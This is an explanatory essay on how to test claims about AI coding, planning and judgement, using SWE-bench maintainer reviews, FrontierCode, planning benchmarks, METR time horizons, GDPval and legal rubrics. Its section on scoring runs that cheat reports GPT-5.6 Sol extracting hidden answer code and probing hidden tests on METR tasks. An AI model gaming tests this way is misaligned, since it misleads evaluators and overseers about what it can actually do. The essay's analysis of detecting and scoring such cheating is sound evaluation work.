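One patch that METR published has a flaw that a reviewer might notice but a test would miss. The agent wrote a function for cutting up text that contains emoji. The function counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and then checks whether the total is zero. The total is never zero, so the check doesn't affect the result, but everyone who reads the code later has to work out why it is there.

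The study was small, and METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a better study, for which METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest).

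METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Even after the adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

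The models were at a disadvantage because, unlike human contributors, they had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the fault it had found in all four of the passing patches in 2025. METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems.

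The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed from model to model, so this is some of the best evidence on whether errors are becoming subtler. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely rose, but many fewer attempts failed the tests and many more fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

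So on the same tasks, some errors moved from a kind that tests catch to one they miss. Those errors also became less serious, which fits the weak form of the hypothesis better than the strong one. METR found only weak evidence that the gap between tests and maintainers was widening, and that evidence largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the results may not hold for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

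### A worked example with 100 patches

A company can make the same comparison on its own code. For example, it could give an older and a newer model the same 100 past issues, run hidden tests on the patches, and ask a maintainer who hasn't seen the test results which patches to merge.

| Result | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passes tests, maintainer would merge | 36 | 45 |
| Passes tests, maintainer would not merge | 24 | 30 |
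| Fails tests, maintainer would merge | 4 | 3 |
| Fails tests, maintainer would not merge | 36 | 22 |

The test score rises from 60% to 75%. The number of patches the maintainer would merge rises from 40 to 48, about half as much. Both measures improve, but a release post would probably give the test score.

The maintainer rejects 60 of the older model's patches, and the tests catch 36 of those, a detection rate of 60%. For the newer model, the tests catch 22 of the 52 rejected patches, or 42%. If the company merged every patch that passed the tests, it would accept 24 bad patches from the older model and 30 from the newer one, so the undetected error rate would rise.

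Still, a patch that passes the tests is no riskier than before. For both models, 40% of the passing patches are bad, but more of the newer model's patches pass. The company gets nine more good patches and six more bad ones, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad patch does.

One hundred patches is also a small sample. If the company treats the two sets as independent, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the eight-point rise in mergeable patches could easily be due to chance. Mixing in some human-written patches, as METR did, would show how strict the maintainer is.

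### FrontierCode

Maintainers don't have time to review every new model, so with FrontierCode, Cognition tries to capture their judgement once and reuse it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The first version had 150 tasks from 36 repositories.

Each task has a list of criteria that a patch must meet for the maintainer to accept it. Some are ordinary hidden tests, and some are commands that build the project and check its formatting. Others look for habits that annoy maintainers:

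- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass there, they can't detect the fault.
- A scope check limits which files the patch may change and how large it may be, so that a model can't fix one bug and rewrite half the project along the way.
- A model grader reads the patch and scores its design and readability against written instructions.

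To avoid the `get_annotation` problem, Cognition uses another model to adapt some tests to the names and wording in the patch. This allows different solutions, but a mistake by the adapting model could change a score.

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged at all. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets. The average score is therefore

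score = share of patches that pass every blocker × average score of those patches.

Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 combines the share of its patches that passed every blocker with the average score of those patches. If 60% passed and averaged 82%, for example, the score would be about 49%, even though a maintainer would merge 60% of the patches. A buyer who wants to know how many patches are mergeable can use the pass rate, which Cognition reports separately.

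One task shows how demanding a blocker can be. It asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that the program should use for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer therefore treated correct use of the function as a blocker.

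The task description asks for the function in every warning, and there is a practical reason to care. This case therefore differs from the problem OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests rejected working code over an implementation detail. It is less clear whether the fault deserves a zero. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer might well have accepted this patch.

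Cognition had each author look for criteria that were too lenient by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and for criteria that were too strict by writing a valid solution unlike the original. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, though this is Cognition's analysis of its own benchmark.

#### The move to version 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) announced harder tasks, including security fixes and work on making programs faster, from 55% more repositories. It has 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

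The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a model should be able to infer. For example, the issue may describe a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both. OpenAI's auditors treated unstated requirements as a defect only when a model couldn't reasonably have inferred them. Cognition's thoroughness criteria are fair if the code contains enough clues, but readers have to trust the maintainers that it does.

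Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on the new version. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between them grew from about 10 points to 28. Another model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth. Cognition changed the tasks, their size and the criteria together, so we can't tell from the scores which change caused the falls. Still, the results show that models with similar scores on one coding test can be far apart on a harder one.

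Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points in Anthropic's tests, a difference small enough to treat with some caution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that, for that version, Cognition ran different models in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and its own product Devin, and reported each model at the effort setting where it did best. Part of any gap may therefore come from the harness.

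Cognition sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure them. It is also an Anthropic customer, and Anthropic's promotional article *Working at the frontier* describes its use of Fable 5. Neither fact shows that the scores are biased, but outsiders can do little to check. When Cognition launched the benchmark, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data. As a result, outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro.

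### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Programmers often worry most about errors that produce no error message. Suppose a model writes a script that adds up a shop's sales by matching each order to a customer record. People who bought without an account have no record, so the script leaves out their orders. It runs without an error and prints a believable total that is 12% too low. If the tests include only registered customers, the script passes them too.

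The simplest way to catch this error is to compare the total with a figure from another source, such as the shop's bank deposits. An evaluator can also add awkward cases to the hidden tests, such as a guest order, a refund or a sale in another currency. Code review helps only if the reviewer knows that the shop takes guest orders. In *Working at the frontier*, Cognition recalls an earlier Claude Opus model that finished a database migration but introduced "a series of subtle bugs along the way". The article gives no count and appears on the website of the company that sells the replacement model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

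Some of these mistakes begin before the model writes any code, when it misunderstands how the existing program works. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes SWE-Atlas-QnA, a benchmark that tests this understanding with 124 questions about 11 real codebases. The agent can run and experiment with the software, but it has to answer in words and leave the code unchanged. In one question, a user of the load-testing tool k6 sees connection times of exactly zero and suspects a bug. A good answer explains that k6 is reusing connections that are already open, so there is no connection time to measure.

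Experts wrote an average of 12.3 required facts for each question. A model grader, Claude Opus 4.5, checks the answer for each fact and fails it if any is missing. If a model includes each fact with probability q, independently of the others, it passes a typical question with probability of about q^12.3. The pass rate is 41% when q is 93% and 27% when q is 90%, so a model that becomes slightly more concise could lose 14 points without stating anything false.

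A drop in the SWE-Atlas-QnA pass rate is hard to interpret on its own. An evaluator should check which facts the failed answers lack and whether they also contain false ones. Omitting a minor detail may not matter to the user, but if the answer to a security question leaves out the one unprotected entry point, the user may conclude that the system is safe. The harness also matters. In July 2026 Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models from 250 to 500, so part of their lead over older models may come from having more steps to explore.

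### What happens after the merge

A company can also track the code that its programmers produce with AI. It can easily collect the merge rate, which is the share of submitted patches that reviewers accept, and the revert rate, which is the share of merged patches that somebody later undoes. If output doubles and both rates stay flat, that suggests quality has held up but doesn't prove it.

That conclusion is partly justified. If the new patches were crashing the product every week, programmers would undo them, and the revert rate would rise. But the rate counts only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the patch. Programmers often fix a fault with a new patch instead, and they won't undo a patch that produces a wrong sales total if they believe the total is correct.

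Suppose a team merges 500 patches a month, 4% of them are faulty, and programmers notice and revert half of the faulty ones, so the revert rate is 2%. With AI, the team merges 1,000 patches a month, 8% are faulty, and programmers notice and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. The revert rate is still 2%, but the number of faulty patches left in the product each month has risen from 10 to 60.

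A flat merge rate has a similar weakness. Reviewers with twice as many patches to read may spend less time on each and accept work they would once have sent back. The kind of work may also have changed, if programmers give the AI many small, safe jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. To check whether quality has held up, the company could take a random sample of merged patches from before and after the change, match them by type of task, and pay experienced programmers to review them again without knowing which period they came from. It could also trace later bug fixes back to the patches that introduced the bugs, allowing the same number of months for bugs to appear in both groups.

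## How to test a claim about planning

Some planning problems allow a stricter check than hidden tests, because a validator program can follow every step of a plan and establish whether it works. Researchers have used such problems for years to argue about whether language models can plan at all. Planning claims in release posts are checked less strictly, because nobody inspects the plan itself.

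### Plans that a program can check

A formal planning problem has a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards.

Suppose there are three blocks. A sits on B, while B and C stand on the table. The only action is to move one block onto another block or onto the table. Its preconditions are that the block has nothing on top of it and that the destination, unless it is the table, has nothing on top either. Its effects are that the block sits in the new place and that whatever was under it is now free. The goal is a tower with C on B and B on A. This plan works:

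1. Move A to the table.
2. Move B onto A.
3. Move C onto B.

The validator simulates the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and applying its effects, then compares the final state with the goal. A plan that begins by moving B fails at once, because A is on top of it. A plan that stops after the second step contains no illegal move but doesn't reach the goal. The validator doesn't rely on a reference solution, so it accepts any plan that works. This avoids a problem in SWE-bench, where tests can reject good code because of a function's name.

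Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the types of objects and the possible actions, and another gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

### The dispute over whether language models can plan

For several years, the evidence suggested that language models couldn't plan well. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argued in 2024 that the models can't plan by themselves, though they can help a planning system. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that sceptics saw the models as pattern matchers that write fluent text but can't reason through a problem with many steps.

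PlanBench, which Kambhampati co-wrote in 2023, was a common test. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes it as a set of problems about stacking blocks and moving goods, along with disguised versions of both. The disguised versions keep the same structure but change the names, so "move" might become "xqv". A classical planner, a program that searches for a plan systematically, performs the same on both versions. A model that relies on familiar words should do worse on the disguised problems, and early models failed them almost completely.

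Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. Their block problems have up to 477 blocks, while those in PlanBench have at most five. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The 2026 revision of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

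| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over the best planner is too small to mean much. It solved four more transport problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones. The disguise can hardly have made them easier, so the gain probably came from chance or from the extra reasoning the model does on disguised problems. Results also varied widely between domains, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 and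 the planner solved 31.

The model's success on disguised problems doesn't seem to depend on recognising the original domains. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and it may have seen similar problems in training. If that explained its success, the disguise should have reduced the number of problems it solved far more in the four domains it never recognised, but the number fell by seven in each group of four domains.

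The claim that language models can't solve such problems is therefore out of date. Kambhampati's side still has a point about guarantees, because a language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like a valid one, while a classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing. Corrêa and colleagues count both as unsolved, though an invalid plan is worse for anyone who acts on it. A validator can catch these errors by checking the plans the model proposes and rejecting the invalid ones, which is roughly what Kambhampati recommended. Classical planners also need far less computation, typically taking seconds on one processor core, and they remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan.

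### Plans under everyday constraints

Google's Natural Plan benchmark is closer to what people ask for than problems written in PDDL, since hardly anybody writes a request that way. It has 1,000 problems about calendar scheduling, 1,000 about planning meetings and 1,600 about planning trips.

Requests like these tend to contain many requirements, and occasional failures on each one add up, as they do with the required facts in SWE-Atlas-QnA. Suppose a trip has eight requirements, including a budget, an arrival time and a hotel with step-free access. If a model meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently of the others, only 78% of its itineraries meet all eight, and an evaluator could report either figure.

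Another approach has the language model translate the request into PDDL and leaves the planning to a classical planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, which tests the translation. The benchmark uses a planner to check that the translated problem is executable, and it varies the number of objects.

A model can write a formal problem that a planner can solve but that doesn't match what the user wanted. For example, a manager might want all five members of a team to meet a client in a single meeting during a visit. If the model writes the goal as each member meeting the client, the planner might correctly solve that goal with a timetable of five separate meetings. To catch this error, an evaluator can have a person write the formal goal independently and compare the two versions.

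### The arithmetic of long tasks

In longer jobs there may be no written plan to validate, and the evaluator sees only the outcome. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep track of them all for a long time. An agent that forgets an order may buy the same stock twice. The business may still make money if sales cover the waste, so an evaluator interested in planning should read the record of orders as well as the final balance.

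A simple formula shows why long jobs are hard even when each step is easy. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the length at which a share s of runs still succeeds:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Steps that 80% survive | Steps that 99% survive |
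|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete a job about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success, though the gain would look trivial in a benchmark table. Even at 99.9% per step, a user who needs 99 runs in 100 to succeed can give the model only ten steps.

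Sinha and colleagues tested this kind of endurance with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number, and adds up the numbers for the words the researchers name. In a single response, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, those lengths correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% accuracy per step, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step produced an 18-fold difference in length.

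#### Why the steps aren't independent

In another version of the experiment, the researchers named one word at a time and the model answered without reasoning first. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But by the 15th step, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 steps to reach that point.

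The models' own mistakes were part of the cause. The researchers edited the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, and found that the more errors a model saw in its past answers, the more new ones it made. Bigger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Since frontier models now usually reason before they answer, this weakness may matter less for them.

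When one error makes others more likely, errors cluster in fewer runs. In 100 runs of 69 steps each, an average accuracy of 99% per step means 69 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about half of the runs contain at least one. If each error typically leads to two more, the same 69 errors may fall in only 23 runs. More runs are then free of errors, but the runs that do contain errors average three each.

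Recovery has the opposite effect, because a coding agent that gets an error message can fix the fault and carry on. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and half of its runs reach 693 steps without any, instead of 69. The formula and the scoring used by Sinha and colleagues don't account for such repairs. However, an agent can repair only the errors it notices, so those that remain after a long job will tend to be ones that produced no error message.

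### What a time horizon measures

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of two hours means the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

To find the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. The set has more than 100 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a human needs, and the horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The professionals are new to the tasks, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, though somebody who already knew the project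 might finish much sooner.

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a task from the group it always failed doesn't help the user.

To measure a model's time horizon, METR also needs tasks that the model fails. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that task set.

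The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January, METR (2026) reported that since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 109 days on its old set of tasks and every 89 days on an enlarged set. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### How to score a run that cheats

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

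METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* converts the longest of the three figures to nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

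A model's success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It solves six without cheating, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (six out of 12) if the evaluator discards the eight runs with cheating.

For a customer who wants the work done, METR's usual method of counting cheating as failure is the most sensible, because the customer's job will have no answer to copy. This method may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no loophole. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means. Discarding the runs in this case left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

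All three methods count undetected cheating as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR looks for cheating with automatic searches, model graders and human reviewers, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. A developer that claims a long horizon should therefore also publish the cheating rate and the scoring rule. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

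### Newer horizons and real work

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

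Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The figures are third-hand, so they need some caution. METR has changed the tasks, so the difference between January's doubling time of 89 days and this one of 3.6 months (about 110 days) doesn't show that progress has slowed.

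Critics doubt that we can infer much about ordinary work from the horizon. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR scores its tasks automatically, few of them involve scarce resources, and in very few does a mistake have severe consequences. These are serious gaps in a test of planning. A builder who has to order materials within a budget and can't undo a wall once it is up needs to plan much more carefully than someone who can try again without losing anything.

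OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some evidence from real work. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 35% when launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

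Between the two October figures, success falls by about 11 points when the task doubles in length. If the same slope held for shorter tasks, OpenAI's agents would succeed 50% of the time on tasks of a little over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. The 50% horizon is nearly seven times as long as the 80% horizon. If steps succeeded or failed independently, it would be only about three times as long, so real tasks of the same length must differ a good deal in difficulty. A buyer who needs reliable work should ask for the 80% figure rather than infer it from the 50% one.

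In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gets a similar number from OpenAI's data, 16 minutes at 80% success, after allowing for unclear or impossible tasks. For Google he gives about nine minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, and concludes that the chart is badly misleading about real work.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of human time, since an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's professionals. Naam finds that this doesn't explain the whole gap. But he compares the companies' figures with extrapolations from a general capability index, not with horizons that METR measured directly. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though its direction is plausible. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its horizons are useful for comparing models on the same tasks,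 but a company that wants to know how long it can leave an agent alone should measure success on its own work.

### Planning errors and the tests that expose them

The most obvious planning error is an invalid step, such as moving block B while A is on top of it, or catching a train that leaves before the traveller reaches the station. A validator finds every such step if the formal description of the problem is right. If a problem has no formal description, an evaluator can run the plan in a simulator or check it against a timetable. The rise from zero problems solved by GPT-3.5 to 245 by Gemini 3.1 Pro is good evidence that plans fail in this way much less often than they did, but it provides little evidence about errors that a validator accepts.

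A plan can also be valid but wasteful. For example, if a tower of ten blocks is correct except that the top two are in the wrong order, four moves can fix it. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often puts all the blocks on the table and rebuilds the tower, which would take 18 moves here. The validator accepts both plans, so both would count as solved in their test. To detect the waste, an evaluator has to compare the plan's length or cost with that of a good reference plan, which a classical planner can often supply.

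A dropped requirement can be harder to notice than waste, which shows up in the bill. If a traveller asks for step-free access, a plan may have connecting trains and a total within budget but book a hotel with stairs, and the traveller may not find out until they arrive. A validator will catch the omission only if the formal goal includes step-free access. For a request in ordinary language, the evaluator should list the requirements before seeing the plan and check each one separately. It also helps to include some impossible requests, such as a trip with a budget below the cheapest fare. The model should answer that no plan meets every requirement. If it produces a complete itinerary instead, it has broken a requirement or invented a price.

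The hardest error to detect is a sound plan for the wrong goal. The timetable with five client meetings has no invalid steps and meets every requirement as the model understood it. The mistake shows up only when the plan is compared with what the manager wanted, not with the model's own statement of the goal. A model can also pursue the wrong goal even when it has understood the request. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden source code, its plan was effective for passing the test, and an automatic scorer that checked only the answer would have given it full marks. METR caught it by examining how the model had reached the answer.

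## How to test a claim about judgement

Suppose a shop owner's lease is about to end and the landlord wants a higher rent. She asks a model whether to renew or move. Two experienced advisers could read the same accounts and disagree. If she renews and the shop does well, nobody will know how it would have done elsewhere, so even five years later the outcome won't show whether renewing was the better choice. The right advice may also depend on something she hasn't mentioned, such as a plan to retire soon, and a good adviser would ask about that.

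A more precise question makes the test easier to mark but less useful. If the evaluator adds that the owner will retire in two years and that the new lease has a penalty for leaving early, most advisers will agree on the answer. But picking out those facts was the part that took judgement, and the evaluator has already done it.

Evaluators therefore use substitutes for an answer key. They ask experts which of two pieces of work is better, mark the work against a rubric, ask whether a client would accept it, or compare predictions with what happened.

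### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test based on comparison. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. These are the occupations that pay the most in total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

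One task in OpenAI's evaluation asks the sound technician of a touring band for a one-page stage plan showing where five musicians need their microphones, amplifiers and speakers. Some requirements, such as the position of the drummer's speaker, are easy to check. Whether a crew in a hurry could work from the page is a matter of professional opinion, so OpenAI uses graders from the same occupation. The grader reads the request and ranks at least two unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour per comparison. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

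Two expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had picked winners at random. A model grader that OpenAI trained for the same job agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

Random disagreement between graders matters less as the number of comparisons grows, but a preference that most graders share doesn't average out. One such preference may be for files that look good. Opus 4.1 excelled at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when OpenAI told it to check its files thoroughly, in instructions that were mostly about layout. Graders may also have recognised some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

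One remedy is to judge substance and presentation separately. AA-Briefcase, a test described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, compares models on task success, analytical quality and presentation quality. It combines the three into one rating, so a buyer who cares mainly about the analysis would want to see the result for each.

A win rate also counts every loss the same. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. About 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and about 26% were bad but not catastrophic. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. In the rest, nearly half, the expert judged the work usable but weaker than the human's.

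The time a model saves depends on how long people spend reviewing and redoing its work. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times as fast as the professionals. But an expert took 109 minutes on average to review each piece, and if the expert then redid everything that fell short, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. The estimate leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes.

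The experiment most directly relevant to judgement is a small one in the GDPval paper's appendix. OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Normal GDPval tasks supply that context, so a high score shows that a model can do professional work once somebody has specified it carefully. A manager who sends two-line requests will probably get worse results than the score suggests.

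#### From a rating to a win rate

OpenAI now uses a second version of GDPval internally. Outsiders more often quote GDPval-AA, in which Artificial Analysis gives models the published tasks with a command line and a web browser. An earlier version of GDPval-AA used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to pick the winners, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Using a model as the grader is far cheaper than paying experts, but it introduces any bias that model has.

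GDPval-AA reports an Elo rating for each model. On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and the general formula is

win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400)).

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866 and Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier, at 1730. The 136-point gap means Opus 5.5 should win about 69% of their pairings, counting a tie as half a win. Fable 5.2 is rated at 1830, so Opus 5.5 should win about 55% of their pairings. The ratings for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each have a margin of error of 26 or 27 points. If the errors are independent, the true win rate between these two models could be anywhere from 50% to 60%.

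Only differences between ratings have a meaning on this scale, because its starting point is arbitrary. Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 is 8% higher than Opus 5's 1730, but this does not mean that Opus 5.5 is 8% better. Artificial Analysis currently sets the starting point by fixing one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had moved the scale to a new anchor, so older ratings are not comparable with current ones. In April, Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark results in a newsletter, listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 1753. Fable 5.2 has the same rating today at its xhigh effort setting. Comparing the two ratings would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had made no progress in seven months.

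### Rubrics in law and medicine

Comparing two pieces of work shows which is better, but both may be poor. With a rubric, graders can mark each piece against a fixed standard. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has published a Legal Agent Benchmark with more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. Legal experts wrote over 75,000 rubric criteria for it, or roughly 60 per task.

LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent reads eight important contracts and some related documents, looking for change-of-control provisions, which may let a customer or lender walk away if the company changes owners. It then assesses the risk and drafts a memo for the deal team and the board. The task's author planted nine legal issues in the documents, and the rubric has 57 criteria covering them.

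Harvey counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion. This strict rule makes sense because partial credit would give a high mark to a memo that explains eight of nine issues well but omits the contract that brings in half of the company's revenue. A buyer who relied on that memo might pay far too much for the company.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports both measures for an independent version with 120 private tasks. These were the top five models in July:

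| Model | Tasks with every criterion met | Share of all criteria met |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.5% | 91.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.5% | 91.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 6.7% | 90% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.0% | 90.1% |

MiniMax-M3 completes more tasks than Sonnet 5 (eight against six) but meets fewer of the criteria. A difference that small in completed tasks could be luck, but such reversals can also be real. Suppose two models each do ten tasks with 50 criteria per task. One misses a single criterion in every task, so it meets 98% of the criteria but completes no tasks. The other does four tasks perfectly and misses ten criteria in each of the remaining six, so it meets 88% and completes four. A lawyer who plans to check and finish every memo may prefer the first model, but it is useless to someone who wants to send memos out unread.

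The two columns together also show that Fable 5's misses must cluster in certain tasks. If it met each criterion 93.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only about 2% of tasks with 60 criteria, but it completed 14.2%. This could happen if a model overlooks whole issues. In the software deal, each planted issue has about six criteria, so a model that misses an issue will probably fail several of them together.

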